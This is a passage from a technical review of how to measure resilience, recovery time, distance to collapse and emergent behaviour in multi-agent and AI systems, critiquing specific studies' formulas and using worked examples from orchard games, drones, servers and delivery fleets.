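In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measure resilience by putting a group of agents into a disturbed state, removing the disturbance and adding up the rewards from then on. A separate robustness score measures performance during the disturbance. Across 82,620 experiments on tasks such as drone flight and traffic control, groups tuned for better normal performance were also more robust and resilient under mild disturbances, but the link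 weakened as the disturbances grew. Neither property carried over reliably from one kind of disturbance to another. For example, a group that coped with noise in every agent's actions could still fail when one agent's observations were noisy.

### Several incidents and several variables

A system may meet more than one incident in a test, and Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues want to reward groups that improve between them. For consecutive incidents with scores *J*₁ and *J*₂, the combined score is

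(*J*₁ + *J*₂) ÷ 2 × (1 + *J*₂ − *J*₁).

They keep the result between 0 and 1 and repeat the step until one number remains. A group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.84, while one that scores 0.8 and then 0.6 gets 0.56.

This rule can indicate learning where there was none when it is used with the term for quiet time. Suppose a group goes through the incident in the worked example twice, at 10 and 110 seconds, and responds identically both times. If the clock runs from the start of the test, the scores are 0.73 and 0.91, and the rule combines them into 0.97, which is higher than either. Restarting the clock before each incident removes the problem if the quiet periods are equally long.

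Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues combine different variables with the harmonic mean, which low values pull down strongly. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.6, so a group can't make up for a collapse in one variable by doing well in the others.

They tried the method on Commons Harvest, a game in which agents pick apples from shared trees. Apples regrow with a probability that depends on how many remain on the tree, and a tree that loses its last apple is permanently lost. The four variables were apples per agent, trees per agent, equality of consumption and hunger. In some groups the agents were small neural networks trained by trial and error, and in others they were run by GPT-4. They removed apples at one, two or three moments, when each apple had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of disappearing.

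Scores mostly fell as the removals became heavier or more frequent, and they fell more steeply for GPT-4. But with the mildest removals, the trained networks scored higher after three events than after two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute this increase to the rule that rewards improvement, and take it as evidence that the metric captures adaptation.

A less flattering explanation is possible. The networks had no memory module, so they are unlikely to have learned from the earlier removals if their training had ended before the test. The third removal came at step 400, after others at steps 50 and 250, so if time was counted from the start, it would have had the most undisturbed time counted in its favour. Chance may also have played a part, since the curves averaged only five episodes.

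### People and GPT-4 in the same orchard

In December 2025, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues published *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, which compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in the same game, each with and without communication. The orchard had six trees and room for 64 apples. A bot that harvested without restraint was present throughout, and the testers also removed apples. The nine scenarios again combined one, two or three removals with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, but the removals skipped any tree down to its last apple.

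People played through remote desktops and could send voice messages of up to ten seconds. The GPT-4 agents received a text description of what they could see and could send messages of up to 50 words. After each scenario they answered 20 questions about what had happened and carried the resulting memories into the next.

The human groups consistently scored higher than the GPT-4 groups. Communication helped them only modestly, because their scores stayed high and stable without it. The GPT-4 groups that couldn't communicate did much worse as the scenarios became harder. Those that could communicate did better at every level of disruption, and their scores dropped sharply only when removals were both frequent and heavy. People also left more apples and trees. One plausible explanation in the study is that people avoided taking the last apples, while GPT-4 agents tended to take them all.

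A longer game ran for 1,000 steps, four times the original length, with slower regrowth. It included only human players because the GPT-4 groups had stripped the orchard before step 250. Human groups that could communicate scored above 0.79 in all nine scenarios. By the end, apples were down to about a quarter of capacity, but about 60% of the trees survived.

GPT-4 was released in 2023, so the gap is weak evidence about current agents. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the weaknesses may extend to other language-model agents that rely on planning, reflection and memory, but they tested only one model in one design.

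Every group also played the scenarios from easiest to hardest, so difficulty and practice increased together. Stable human scores could mean that harsher removals did not affect people, or that practice made up for them. Having some groups play the scenarios in a different order would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

A sensible response can also lower the score. Equality of consumption fell slightly in groups that communicated, probably because players kept the greedy bot away from the apples, according to the study. Blocking the source of the disturbance surely helps the players, but it registered as a loss on the equality measure.

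### Choosing what counts as normal

The 2024 study compared each kind of group with its own undisturbed performance. In the 2025 comparison, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues replaced these separate baselines with a shared one, because the groups behaved differently even without disturbances. To calculate the shared baseline for each variable, they averaged each group's curve over five episodes, took the median of that averaged curve over time, and took the median of the four groups' results.

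Suppose group A normally has 40 apples available and group B has 20, so their shared baseline is 30.

| | Normal | After a disturbance | Score against own baseline | Score against shared baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Group B | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Group B keeps a larger share of its apples, but group A still has more. Scoring a group against its own baseline measures how well it preserves its normal performance, so a group can score well because that performance was low to begin with. If the groups share a baseline, the score measures how well each performs under disturbance, which includes how well it performed before.

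The choice of baseline affects how to read both studies. In 2024 the testers also sent in two greedy bots for a limited time, and the GPT-4 groups scored higher than the trained networks in all three versions. The GPT-4 groups' apple supply moved back towards its reference curve after the bots left, which looks like recovery. But that curve also came from GPT-4 agents, which tended to harvest too fast. In 2025 humans may have led as much because they harvested better in normal conditions as because they handled shocks better. Publishing scores against both baselines would have shown how much each contributed.

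A shared baseline has problems of its own. It depends on who takes part, so adding a fifth group could change every group's score. It is also constant over time, so if apples ordinarily dwindle during a game, a group could score above 1 early on and below 1 later without any disturbance.

For tests of fault tolerance, an agent's own baseline is often the better choice. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) made AI agents' tools fail and compared the results with fault-free runs. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, or to about 40% of the fault-free score. They tested two sizes of gpt-oss, an older open model, and the larger kept no greater share of its score than the smaller. An operator choosing an agent would also want the raw scores under faults, since an agent that loses half its performance may still outperform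 a weaker one that loses none.

### A formula that counts duration twice

The formula printed in the 2025 comparison differs from the 2024 version in a way that looks like a mistake. In 2024, *F* was one area divided by another, so the units of time cancelled. In 2025 it is the integral of performance divided by reference,

*F* = ∫ *P*(*t*) ÷ *R*(*t*) d*t*,

which already grows with the length of the phase. The formula for the score then multiplies it by that length again. In the worked example, *F* becomes 7 instead of 0.7 and *G* becomes 19.5 instead of 0.65, so the score is

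(10 + 7 × 10 + 19.5 × 30) ÷ 50 = 13.3,

where the 2024 version gives 0.73. A system that lost nothing at all would score 20.2, although the text says that 1 means agreement with the baseline.

The software probably used a different formula, since a threshold such as 0.79 would be meaningless on a scale where undisturbed runs score in the tens or hundreds. Dividing each integral by the length of its phase would correct the formula. The corrected version gives exactly the same results as the 2024 version when the baseline is flat, as in the 2025 study, but the two can differ when the reference curve changes. For example, if the reference is 10 apples in the first half of a phase and 2 in the second, and the group has 5 and then 2, the ratio of the areas is 0.58 but the average of the ratios is 0.75.

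The same formula appears in a later study, *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026), which ranks recorded games by their scores and infers from the ranking what to reward when training new agents. An error would do more harm there, because the printed formula can change a ranking. For example, a second system might also meet an incident at 10 seconds but decline slowly to 0.6 by 30 seconds and stay there until 50. The 2024 formula gives it 0.76, slightly better than the worked example's 0.73. The printed formula gives it 11.4, worse than the worked example's 13.3. The study's main finding is that a mixture of individual and learned rewards reduced collapses of the shared resource. This finding is easier to trust because anyone can count collapses without the score.

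### How long recovery takes

Operators often want to know simply how long a system takes to recover. Reliability engineers have long used the mean time to recovery for servers and networks, which are either working or not. Groups of AI agents are harder to classify because they can keep running while their reasoning goes wrong. Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, adapts the measure to this case and divides each recovery into three parts:

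recovery time = time to detect + time to decide + time to execute.

Or's definitions differ on when recovery time starts. The formal definition starts it when the system detects the fault, which would leave out detection time. A system that notices a fault after an hour and repairs it in six seconds could have a recovery time of six seconds or just over an hour, depending on the definition.

In Or's test of the measure, a program searched news articles in 200 simulated runs and treated a poor match as a fault. It then chose one of four remedies at random, with some more likely than others. The median recovery took 6.21 seconds. Retrying a tool took 4.46 seconds, making a new plan 5.94, returning to an earlier state 6.99 and asking a human for approval 12.22. Since the delays for deciding and acting were simulated, these figures mostly reflect the experiment's settings. The test shows that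 the measure can be calculated, but not how fast real agents or their supervisors recover.

The paper also misreads one of its own results. It divides the recovery time by the mean time between faults, 6.73 seconds, and subtracts the result from 1:

1 − 6.21 ÷ 6.73 = 0.077.

Or takes this to mean that the system spent about 8% of its time on corrective action. But the paper itself proves that this number is a lower limit on the share of time spent working *normally*. The actual share, by the paper's formula, is

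6.73 ÷ (6.73 + 6.21) = 52%,

so recovery took up the other 48%. Even that may be too generous. It assumes that the 6.73 seconds run from the end of one recovery to the next fault. If they run from one fault to the next, the system worked normally only 8% of the time.

A second formula in the paper, meant to allow for unusually slow recoveries, inverts the confidence level. For 90% confidence, it adds a third of a standard deviation to the mean, which gives about 7 seconds here. The inequality behind it requires adding three standard deviations, which gives about 13 seconds. In the simulation, one recovery in ten took longer than 10.73 seconds, which confirms that 7 seconds is too low.

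Other studies avoid the confusion over the clock by reporting detection separately. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) does this for 23 kinds of fault in a system of six AI components, with 100 trials for each set-up. *When to Intervene?* (2026) counts steps instead of seconds. Its agents usually recognised an error about one step after making it, but the time from recognition to recovery varied much more, although the median recovery took two steps for every model. *From Detection to Action* (2026), which uses language models to control chemical equipment after a fault, distinguishes the time for each decision from the total time until the process is stable.

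Testers also need to define when a recovery ends. Performance that fluctuates may reach its normal level and then drop again, as it apparently did in the DCAS tests. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (Bennis, Samarakoon and colleagues, 2025) suggests waiting to call a recovery complete until the average and variability of performance, or its whole distribution, have returned to the baseline. Control engineers use a similar measure called settling time, and they also record overshoot, which is how far a system goes past its target on the way back.

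Averages of recovery time are most misleading when some failures are permanent. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents that reason their way around a broken tool with agents that follow prewritten fallback routes. Reasoning takes 1 to 2.5 seconds for one failure and 3 to 4 seconds for three at once. A prewritten fallback takes about 10 milliseconds, but when several tools fail in a combination the programmer didn't foresee, the agent silently skips the missing steps and never recovers. An average over successful recoveries would leave out these failures and make the prewritten fallback look more than a hundred times better.

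Results should therefore include both the share of failures from which a system recovers and the time it takes to recover, as the DCAS results do. Recovery time also doesn't capture effort, which some tests of household robots measure separately as recovery cost.

Recovery times are hard to compare between tests, even when the start and end of recovery are clear. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes direct measurements that reversed the conclusions of earlier published comparisons and showed the effect of a fault changing over successive failures. It recommends reporting the software configuration, the workload, the timing of the fault and what earlier recoveries had left behind. For example, a replacement component that has to rebuild its stored data may take much longer to recover than one that starts with the data.

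## Measuring how close a system is to collapse

Recovery times and lost area describe disturbances that the system recovered from. They don't show how much worse a disturbance would have to be to prevent recovery, such as how many corridors can close before the delivery fleet ends up in gridlock. Complexity scientists mostly estimate the distance to such a collapse from the return rate, basin stability or critical slowing down, and these can give very different estimates for the same system.

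### A ball in a valley

Holling pictured a ball in a landscape of valleys. *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) adds that the ball moves through something as thick as honey, so it has no momentum and rolls downhill from wherever a push leaves it. The bottom of each valley is a stable state, and the ridge between two valleys is the boundary between their basins of attraction.

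A hard push can move the ball out of a valley, but the ball can also roll away by itself if the landscape changes until the valley flattens out. The point at which the valley disappears is a tipping point.

A short equation has both features:

d*x*/d*t* = *r* + *x* − *x*³.

Here *x* is the state of the system, say the fleet's performance on an arbitrary scale, and *r* is its working conditions, with lower values meaning worse conditions. The state stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which at *r* = 0 happens at *x* = 1, 0 and −1. If *x* starts just above 0, it rises to 1, and if it starts just below 0, it falls to −1. So 1 is the good state, −1 is the collapsed state, and 0 is the boundary between them.

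The slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3*x*², gives the speed of recovery. At *x* = 1 the slope is −2, so a small deviation shrinks as e^(−2*t*) and the recovery time is 1/2. The same steps for worse conditions give these figures:

| Conditions *r* | Good state | Edge of its basin | Distance to the edge | Recovery time | Share of random pushes that return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% |
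| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 1.17 | 72% |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 5.3 | 55% |

Near *r* = −0.385 the good state meets the edge of its basin and vanishes, and the system falls to about −1.15. Raising *r* back to 0 doesn't return the system to the good state, because the collapsed state is still stable there and disappears only when *r* rises above +0.385.

### Estimating the distance

The return rate, λ in the earlier formula for engineering resilience, is the rate at which a small deviation shrinks. A tester can estimate it by giving the system a small push and timing the decay. If a shortfall of 40 deliveries an hour halves in seven minutes, then λ = ln 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.1 per minute, and the recovery time is about ten minutes. In a system with many variables, the deviation is a combination of patterns that fade at different rates, and the slowest of these rates is the return rate.

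Basin stability is the probability that the system returns after a random push, which may be a large one. Menck and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They draw *T* starting states at random from a chosen region, run the model from each and count the number *M* that return. The estimate and its standard error are

*S* = *M* ÷ *T* and √(*S*(1 − *S*) ÷ *T*).

If the delivery robots return to normal operation from 430 of 500 random arrangements, their estimated basin stability is 0.86, with a standard error of 0.016. This measure counts every recovery, however long it takes, so *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (2016) proposes a stricter version that can count only recoveries within an acceptable time.

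The percentages in the last column of the table depend heavily on the choice of pushes, which here are spread evenly between −1 and +1. At *r* = −0.38 the system is on the verge of collapse, yet it still recovers from 55% of the pushes, because every upward push is harmless. The figure stays above 50% up to the tipping point and then drops to zero. A tester would do well to also report the smallest push that causes collapse, which is 0.11 at *r* = −0.38.

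Critical slowing down is the tendency of a system to recover more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. In the table, the recovery time grows tenfold. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) suggested that such signs might warn of collapse in ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* supports the idea with a laboratory experiment in which cyanobacteria recovered more slowly from disturbances as they neared a tipping point.

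Nobody has to push the system on purpose, since small random disturbances push it all the time. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Anticipating critical transitions*, describe the traces that slow recovery leaves in ordinary records: the fluctuations grow, and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. For small fluctuations under steady random noise of strength σ, with measurements Δ*t* apart,

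variance = σ² ÷ 2λ and lag-1 autocorrelation = e^(−λΔ*t*).

Lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between each measurement and the next. With a measurement every half unit of time, it rises from 0.37 to 0.65 and then 0.91 down the table, while the variance grows to 2.3 and then 10.5 times its first value. An analyst calculates both in a window that slides along the record and looks for an upward trend.

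### Fast recovery in a narrow valley

In this equation the return rate and the distance to the edge shrink almost in proportion, so a tester could use either. That is a property of the equation, and Menck and colleagues give a model without it. Forest cover *C* grows at rate *g* and dies at rate *m*, but trees draw up the water that later falls as rain, so below a critical cover the forest can't grow at all:

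d*C*/d*t* = *g*(1 − *C*)*C* − *mC* above the critical cover, and −*mC* below it.

The forest settles at *C* = 1 − *m*/*g* and returns there at the rate *g* − *m*, neither of which depends on the critical cover. With *g* = 2 and *m* = 0.5, the forest covers 75% of the land and has a recovery time of 0.67. If drought raises the critical cover from 20% to 70%, the forest's margin above it falls from 55 percentage points to 5, but the recovery time is still 0.67. Recovery from small disturbances doesn't slow as this forest gets closer to collapse, so it can't be used to detect the danger.

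The two measures can rank designs in opposite orders. Menck and colleagues simulated networks of 100 oscillators that have to stay in step, as generators in a power grid do. As the wiring became more random, the standard measure based on small deviations improved, while basin stability fell exponentially. They conjecture that real power grids and nervous systems, whose wiring lies between regular and random, are a compromise between the two kinds of stability.

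Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in a machine. They used trial-and-error learning to train two controllers to balance a pendulum on a moving cart, one in a detailed model of the laboratory equipment and the other in a simplified model without friction. Both balanced the pendulum in simulation, and the second controller behaved much the same in either model, except that the cart swung somewhat more widely.

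Xu and Tran then ran both controllers in the detailed model from 80,979 starting states, many of them far from upright. The controller from the detailed model recovered from 57% of them and the other from 20%. On the real equipment, the first withstood taps that tilted the pendulum by up to about 14 degrees. The second let the pendulum fall or ran off the track in three of five runs, even though nobody touched it, and shook constantly in the other two. The percentages are a fair comparison of the two controllers, but they don't measure basin volume, because Xu and Tran took most of their samples around starting states that had already succeeded.

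### Overload that outlasts its cause

Large computer services can also get stuck in a collapsed state. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) gave the name "metastable failure" to cases where a trigger overloads a service and the overload continues after the trigger has gone. They write that nothing in the service's past points to the possibility of such a failure, and that these failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

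For example, suppose a database can handle 300 requests a second and sits behind a cache, a fast store of recent answers. If the cache handles nine requests in ten, the service can handle 3,000 a second. If the cache then loses its contents, all 3,000 requests reach the database, most of them time out, and the answers that would refill the cache never arrive in time. The service is safe from this below 300 requests a second, but as Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, operators knowingly accept the risk of running above such limits because staying below them would waste most of the capacity. They classify at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade as metastable failures.

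Repeated requests can do the same damage. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A program in front of the server resends any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. The service recovers from a small surge, but after a larger one the backlog grows without limit, even though demand has returned to 30.

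The edge of the basin can be estimated by hand as a queue of about 4 × 35 = 140 requests, beyond which a new request waits more than four steps. Each request then arrives at least twice, so the server faces 60 or more requests a step and falls further behind. A surge to 65 requests a step adds 30 to the queue each step. If the surge lasts three steps, the queue reaches 90, and the spare capacity of 5 requests a step clears it in 18 steps. If it lasts six, the queue reaches about 180 and never clears.

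This service has the same weakness as the forest. Any queue shorter than 140 requests shrinks by 5 a step, so the speed of recovery doesn't show where the edge is. Halving the timeout to two steps would lower the edge to about 70 requests, but small surges would clear as fast as before. A rise in normal demand to 34 would be easier to notice, because queues would then shrink by only 1 a step.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute such failures to a loop of components that each stabilise themselves but destabilise one another, and they object to treating all of them as overload. The resending program protects its clients and the server works through its queue, and either would be harmless alone. They describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept oscillating, which a search for overload could miss. Under this diagnosis, operators may not need to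 turn customers away, as they usually do. In the simulation, it was enough for the server to process original requests before repeated ones.

Brooker (2021) recommends the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thinks it overstates its novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers know the pattern well. Testers can therefore borrow existing tools from those fields. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and emulated services to predict the conditions that make a service vulnerable. AI agents that repeatedly call a slow tool could plausibly act like the resending program.

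### Slowing down in damaged drones

Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of critical slowing down on an autonomous machine, reported in *Early warning signals for loss of control*. They cut the tip off one propeller of a four-rotor drone and had it hover, circle and fly between set points, sometimes in the wind of a large fan. With 30% of the blade gone, the drone consistently lost control and shot upwards. At 15%, this happened occasionally, in demanding flights. At 10%, the drone flew almost as well as an undamaged one.

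The researchers calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation of each rotor's speed in windows of 0.6 seconds, over 247 flights of about a minute. The autocorrelation rose as the damage increased, wherever the damage was. They also found unintended weaknesses. Damage to a rear rotor had more effect than damage to a front one, probably because the battery is towards the back and makes the rear rotors work harder.

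The trend is clear across many flights, but it would be a weak warning sign for a single drone. A reading from a drone with 10% damage exceeded one from an undamaged drone 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. At 15% damage, it did so 76% of the time. The analysis probably understated the signal because it included only flights that ended without a crash and pooled all four rotors, although most of the increase came from the damaged one.

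A damaged propeller also vibrates more, and vibration might change the autocorrelation whether or not the drone is nearer to losing control. Results from a second drone reduce this doubt slightly. Its software relied less on the sensors that vibration disturbs, and it could still hover with 55% damage. Its autocorrelation also rose with damage, but in a way that van Beers and colleagues consider consistent with its greater tolerance. The drones differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the rise in autocorrelation comes from lost stability.

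The method's main attraction is that it needs no model of the drone. But it does need a record of healthy flight for comparison, and it can't show how far away the threshold is. If a drone was already close to instability when it left the factory, its record would be misleading from the start. The researchers also did their calculations after the flights, so a working onboard alarm has yet to be demonstrated.

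### Mapping the basins of learned controllers

Trial-and-error learning has become the standard way to make humanoid robots walk. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) note in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* that analysis of the resulting controllers' stability is lacking. They prove that deviations shrink exponentially if the training rewards follow a design borrowed from control theory. The proof covers optimal controllers, which real training only approximates.

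Other researchers try to map the basin itself. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) trains neural networks to estimate it and checks them against 50,000 simulated starts for each system. The estimates covered most of the true basin for a simple wheeled vehicle and less of it for a drone. They missed some safe starts but marked none of the unsafe simulated starts as safe, which would have been the more dangerous error. Formal guarantees tend to be even more cautious. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) certifies a region around the upright position for a learned pendulum controller, but the guarantee covers only small disturbances.

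For language agents, the nearest equivalent so far is *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026). It increases the number of facts an agent must track in a long task and the dependencies among them. Agents went from reliable work to collapse over a narrow range, which differed between models. Their beliefs about the task generally went wrong before they took their first invalid action, so checking those beliefs could give a tester some warning. This may not be a tipping point in the equation's sense, because success can drop sharply as tasks grow even without two stable states. A tester could investigate this by shrinking the task again mid-run and seeing whether the agent recovers.

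### False alarms and missing warnings

Kefi (2013) shows that slowing down happens generally when a system becomes more sensitive to outside disturbances, even if no catastrophic change lies ahead. At a demand of 34, for example, the simulated server's queues clear slowly whether or not anything resends requests, but without the resending there is no threshold beyond which the server collapses.

*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) finds that common indicators can also have severe error rates, even under favourable assumptions, and that an indicator based on a model of the system can do better. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) reports a newer problem, which an AI research system worked on for 50 hours with some human help. The AI built ten-variable models whose return rates never changed, while the variables increasingly amplified one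 another's disturbances before these died out. The standard detector raised false alarms on these models, and more data made it worse. The fluctuations in such a model do change, so a longer record presumably makes the trend easier to detect but no more relevant to collapse.

A system can also collapse without slowing down first, as in the forest model. Scheffer and colleagues add that a single large shock may cause such a collapse, and that very noisy systems usually jump to another state long before the tipping point. Repeated recoveries can be falsely reassuring. Caribbean coral reefs recovered from one tropical storm after another and were considered resilient until a sea urchin disease set off their collapse in the 1980s.

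Scheffer and colleagues claim less for the method than its critics sometimes suppose. They call slowing down a "broad spectrum" indicator, a reason to look more closely. That is a reasonable standard for grounding a drone until someone inspects it, but hardly for declaring one safe. For noisy systems, they suggest watching for brief visits to the other state, which they call flickering. Testers of machines can also find the threshold directly by simulating larger and larger shocks until the system fails to return, an option ecologists mostly lack.

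### Too many dimensions

A fleet of 50 robots has hundreds of variables, too many to map its basin. Menck and colleagues, whose own networks had 300 variables, argue that mapping is unnecessary because the standard error depends on the number of trials, not the number of variables.

The reply is correct about the error but doesn't settle which starting states to sample. Suppose the fleet recovers only if each of its 50 robots starts within a particular 90% of its range. The fleet then recovers from 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of random starts, although no single robot is especially fragile. Menck and colleagues advise choosing a region of starting states from which the system recovers more than one sixth of the time, which keeps the standard error of 500 trials below a tenth of the estimate. But testers can change the score by changing the region, so they should fix the region before comparing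 systems.

The formula can also understate the error for high scores. If the system returns in all 500 trials, the formula gives an error of zero, yet a system that fails 0.6% of the time would return in all 500 about one time in 20.

*Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) finds that sampling gives meaningful estimates of basin stability when a basin's edge is fractal, but not always when the basin is riddled with holes, so that states that lead to collapse lie arbitrarily close to safe ones.

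It is unclear what a random starting state would be for an AI agent, since most random contents of its memory would be gibberish. Menck and colleagues suggest combining basin stability with an uneven distribution of disturbances, and a changeload could supply that distribution. The estimate would then not account for any disturbances missing from the changeload.

### A landscape that moves as the system learns

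All of these measures require the landscape to stay fixed during measurement, but an adaptive system may reshape it while recovering. Bennis and colleagues distinguish elasticity, the return to a preferred state, from plasticity, in which a system reorganises itself to keep working. Return rate and basin stability are suited to measuring elasticity. If the delivery fleet responds to a blocked corridor by adopting equally good new routes, a test that counts only a return to the old routes as recovery will record a failure. Counting a return to any state with acceptable performance avoids this mistake.

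Whether a system learns matters less than how fast it learns relative to how fast it recovers. If a controller recovers in seconds and learns overnight, a tester can treat the landscape as fixed during each trial and repeat the trials after every update. Repeating them takes a lot of computation, but the simulations can run automatically. An alarm like the one for drones compares new readings with a record of the healthy system. An update may change what healthy readings look like, so that record would need renewing too, preferably after a separate check that the updated system is sound.

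When a system learns as fast as it recovers, the model has to include the learning. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a two-step task. The state is the probability *p* that an agent chooses one of two options, and the updates to *p* have stable points at 0 and 1 and an unstable point between them. Learning moves *p* to 0 if it starts below the unstable point and to 1 if it starts above. A disturbance that pushes *p* across the unstable point can therefore have a lasting effect, even if performance soon looks normal. Nobody could map such points for the millions of adjustable numbers in a large neural network, but a tester could still disturb several copies of an agent by different amounts, let them go on learning, and see which ones end up behaving alike.

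## Detecting and measuring emergent behaviour

A tester can measure how close a system is to gridlock only if somebody has already thought of gridlock, but emergent behaviour may be something that nobody planned or thought of. Researchers have proposed several ways to detect it in recorded data, most of which use ideas from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty.

### Weak and strong emergence

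Philosophers distinguish strong from weak emergence. *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) defines a phenomenon as strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the parts. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines a large-scale state as weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions but can be derived only by simulation.

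Bedau's example is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only if it has two or three live neighbours. One arrangement of five live cells, the R pentomino, spreads wildly and irregularly. The rule determines whether the growth ever stops, but as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run the game. It stops after 1,103 steps. According to Bedau, even an unimaginably fast calculator would have to simulate the game to find this out, so the limitation isn't a human one.

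Weak emergence is the kind testers need, because a fleet's behaviour follows from its code, hardware and surroundings, so a faithful enough simulation will reproduce it. If the behaviour were strongly emergent, a simulation built from the rules for single robots could fail to reproduce it, however good those rules were. In *On Engineering and Emergence*, Fromm concludes that only simulations and experiments can detect the unpredictable properties of multi-agent systems.

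Bedau's definition is narrower than everyday engineering usage. The backlog of requests in the San Francisco blackout arose from the whole fleet, but it wasn't weakly emergent by his definition because a one-line inequality predicts it without simulation. The way stopped cars blocked one another may have been weakly emergent. Chalmers uses a looser definition that counts anything unexpected given the rules for the parts, which makes emergence depend partly on the observer. A tester has no reason to ignore a dangerous backlog just because a formula predicts it, and the formula takes less computation than a simulation.

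Needing a simulation isn't enough to establish emergence either, since pure noise might need one too. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain therefore adds that the large-scale states must be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full list of them captures their pattern.

### A fall in entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

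*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none.

Mnif and Müller-Schloer (2011), in *Quantitative Emergence*, used entropy to measure emergence in organic computing, a research programme on technical systems that organise themselves. When parts fall into a pattern, they become easier to predict, so the basic measure is

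emergence = entropy at the start − entropy at the end.

If the delivery robots are spread evenly over the four zones of an upper floor, the zone of a robot picked at random has an entropy of 2 bits. If an hour later half of them are crowded around the lift upstairs and half around the lift downstairs, the entropy has fallen to 1 bit. A tester needs only the robots' positions to calculate this, and could do it while the fleet is running.

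However, if the tester records floors instead of zones, the entropy *rises* from 0 to 1 bit, because every robot started upstairs. Gershenson and Heylighen argue more generally in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* that the same system can appear to be organising or disorganising itself, depending on how finely the observer describes it.

Entropy also does not show where the order came from. It would have fallen by the same amount if a manager had told the robots to wait by the lifts. It does not distinguish a jam from a tidy queue either. Cakar, Mnif and colleagues (2007) wrote that the aim of organic computing was to find systems that organise themselves to achieve a well-defined goal, and a tester has to specify that goal separately.

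### When a coarse description predicts better

Hoel and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, compared descriptions of the same system. They counted a system as causally emergent if a coarse description captures its causes and effects better than a detailed one. The comparison uses mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

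*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* given *X*).

The tester puts the system into each of its possible states equally often and calculates the mutual information between that state and the next.

Suppose a fleet has three working arrangements and one gridlocked one. Its next state is equally likely to be any of the three working arrangements unless it is in gridlock, which it never leaves. If the tester starts it in each of the four states equally often, the next state has an entropy of 2 bits. Once the starting state is known, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits for each working arrangement and zero for gridlock, which averages 1.19 bits. The mutual information between the starting state and the next state is therefore 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

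Merging the three working arrangements into one state called "working" leaves two states. If each is set as the starting state equally often, the next state has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the starting state removes all of that uncertainty. The coarse description therefore gives 1 bit and the detailed one 0.81 bits, so the fleet counts as causally emergent.

That advantage comes entirely from the weighting. The tester starts the fleet in gridlock half the time in the coarse description, but only a quarter of the time in the detailed one. If gridlock gets half the starts in the detailed description too, with the rest shared equally, that description also gives exactly 1 bit. The example shows that it is sensible to monitor whether the fleet is working or gridlocked, since this distinction keeps everything that helps to predict the future, but it hardly shows that the fleet has extra causal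 power at the large scale.

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) object in *Reconciling emergences* that the method relies on strong assumptions that rarely hold in practice. A tester with a good simulator can put a fleet into any state, but nobody would do that to a fleet in service.

### Two robots in a corridor

Rosas and colleagues start from the parts instead. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each moves to its own left or its own right at random. They pass if both go left or both go right. Otherwise, they end up on the same side of the corridor and block each other.

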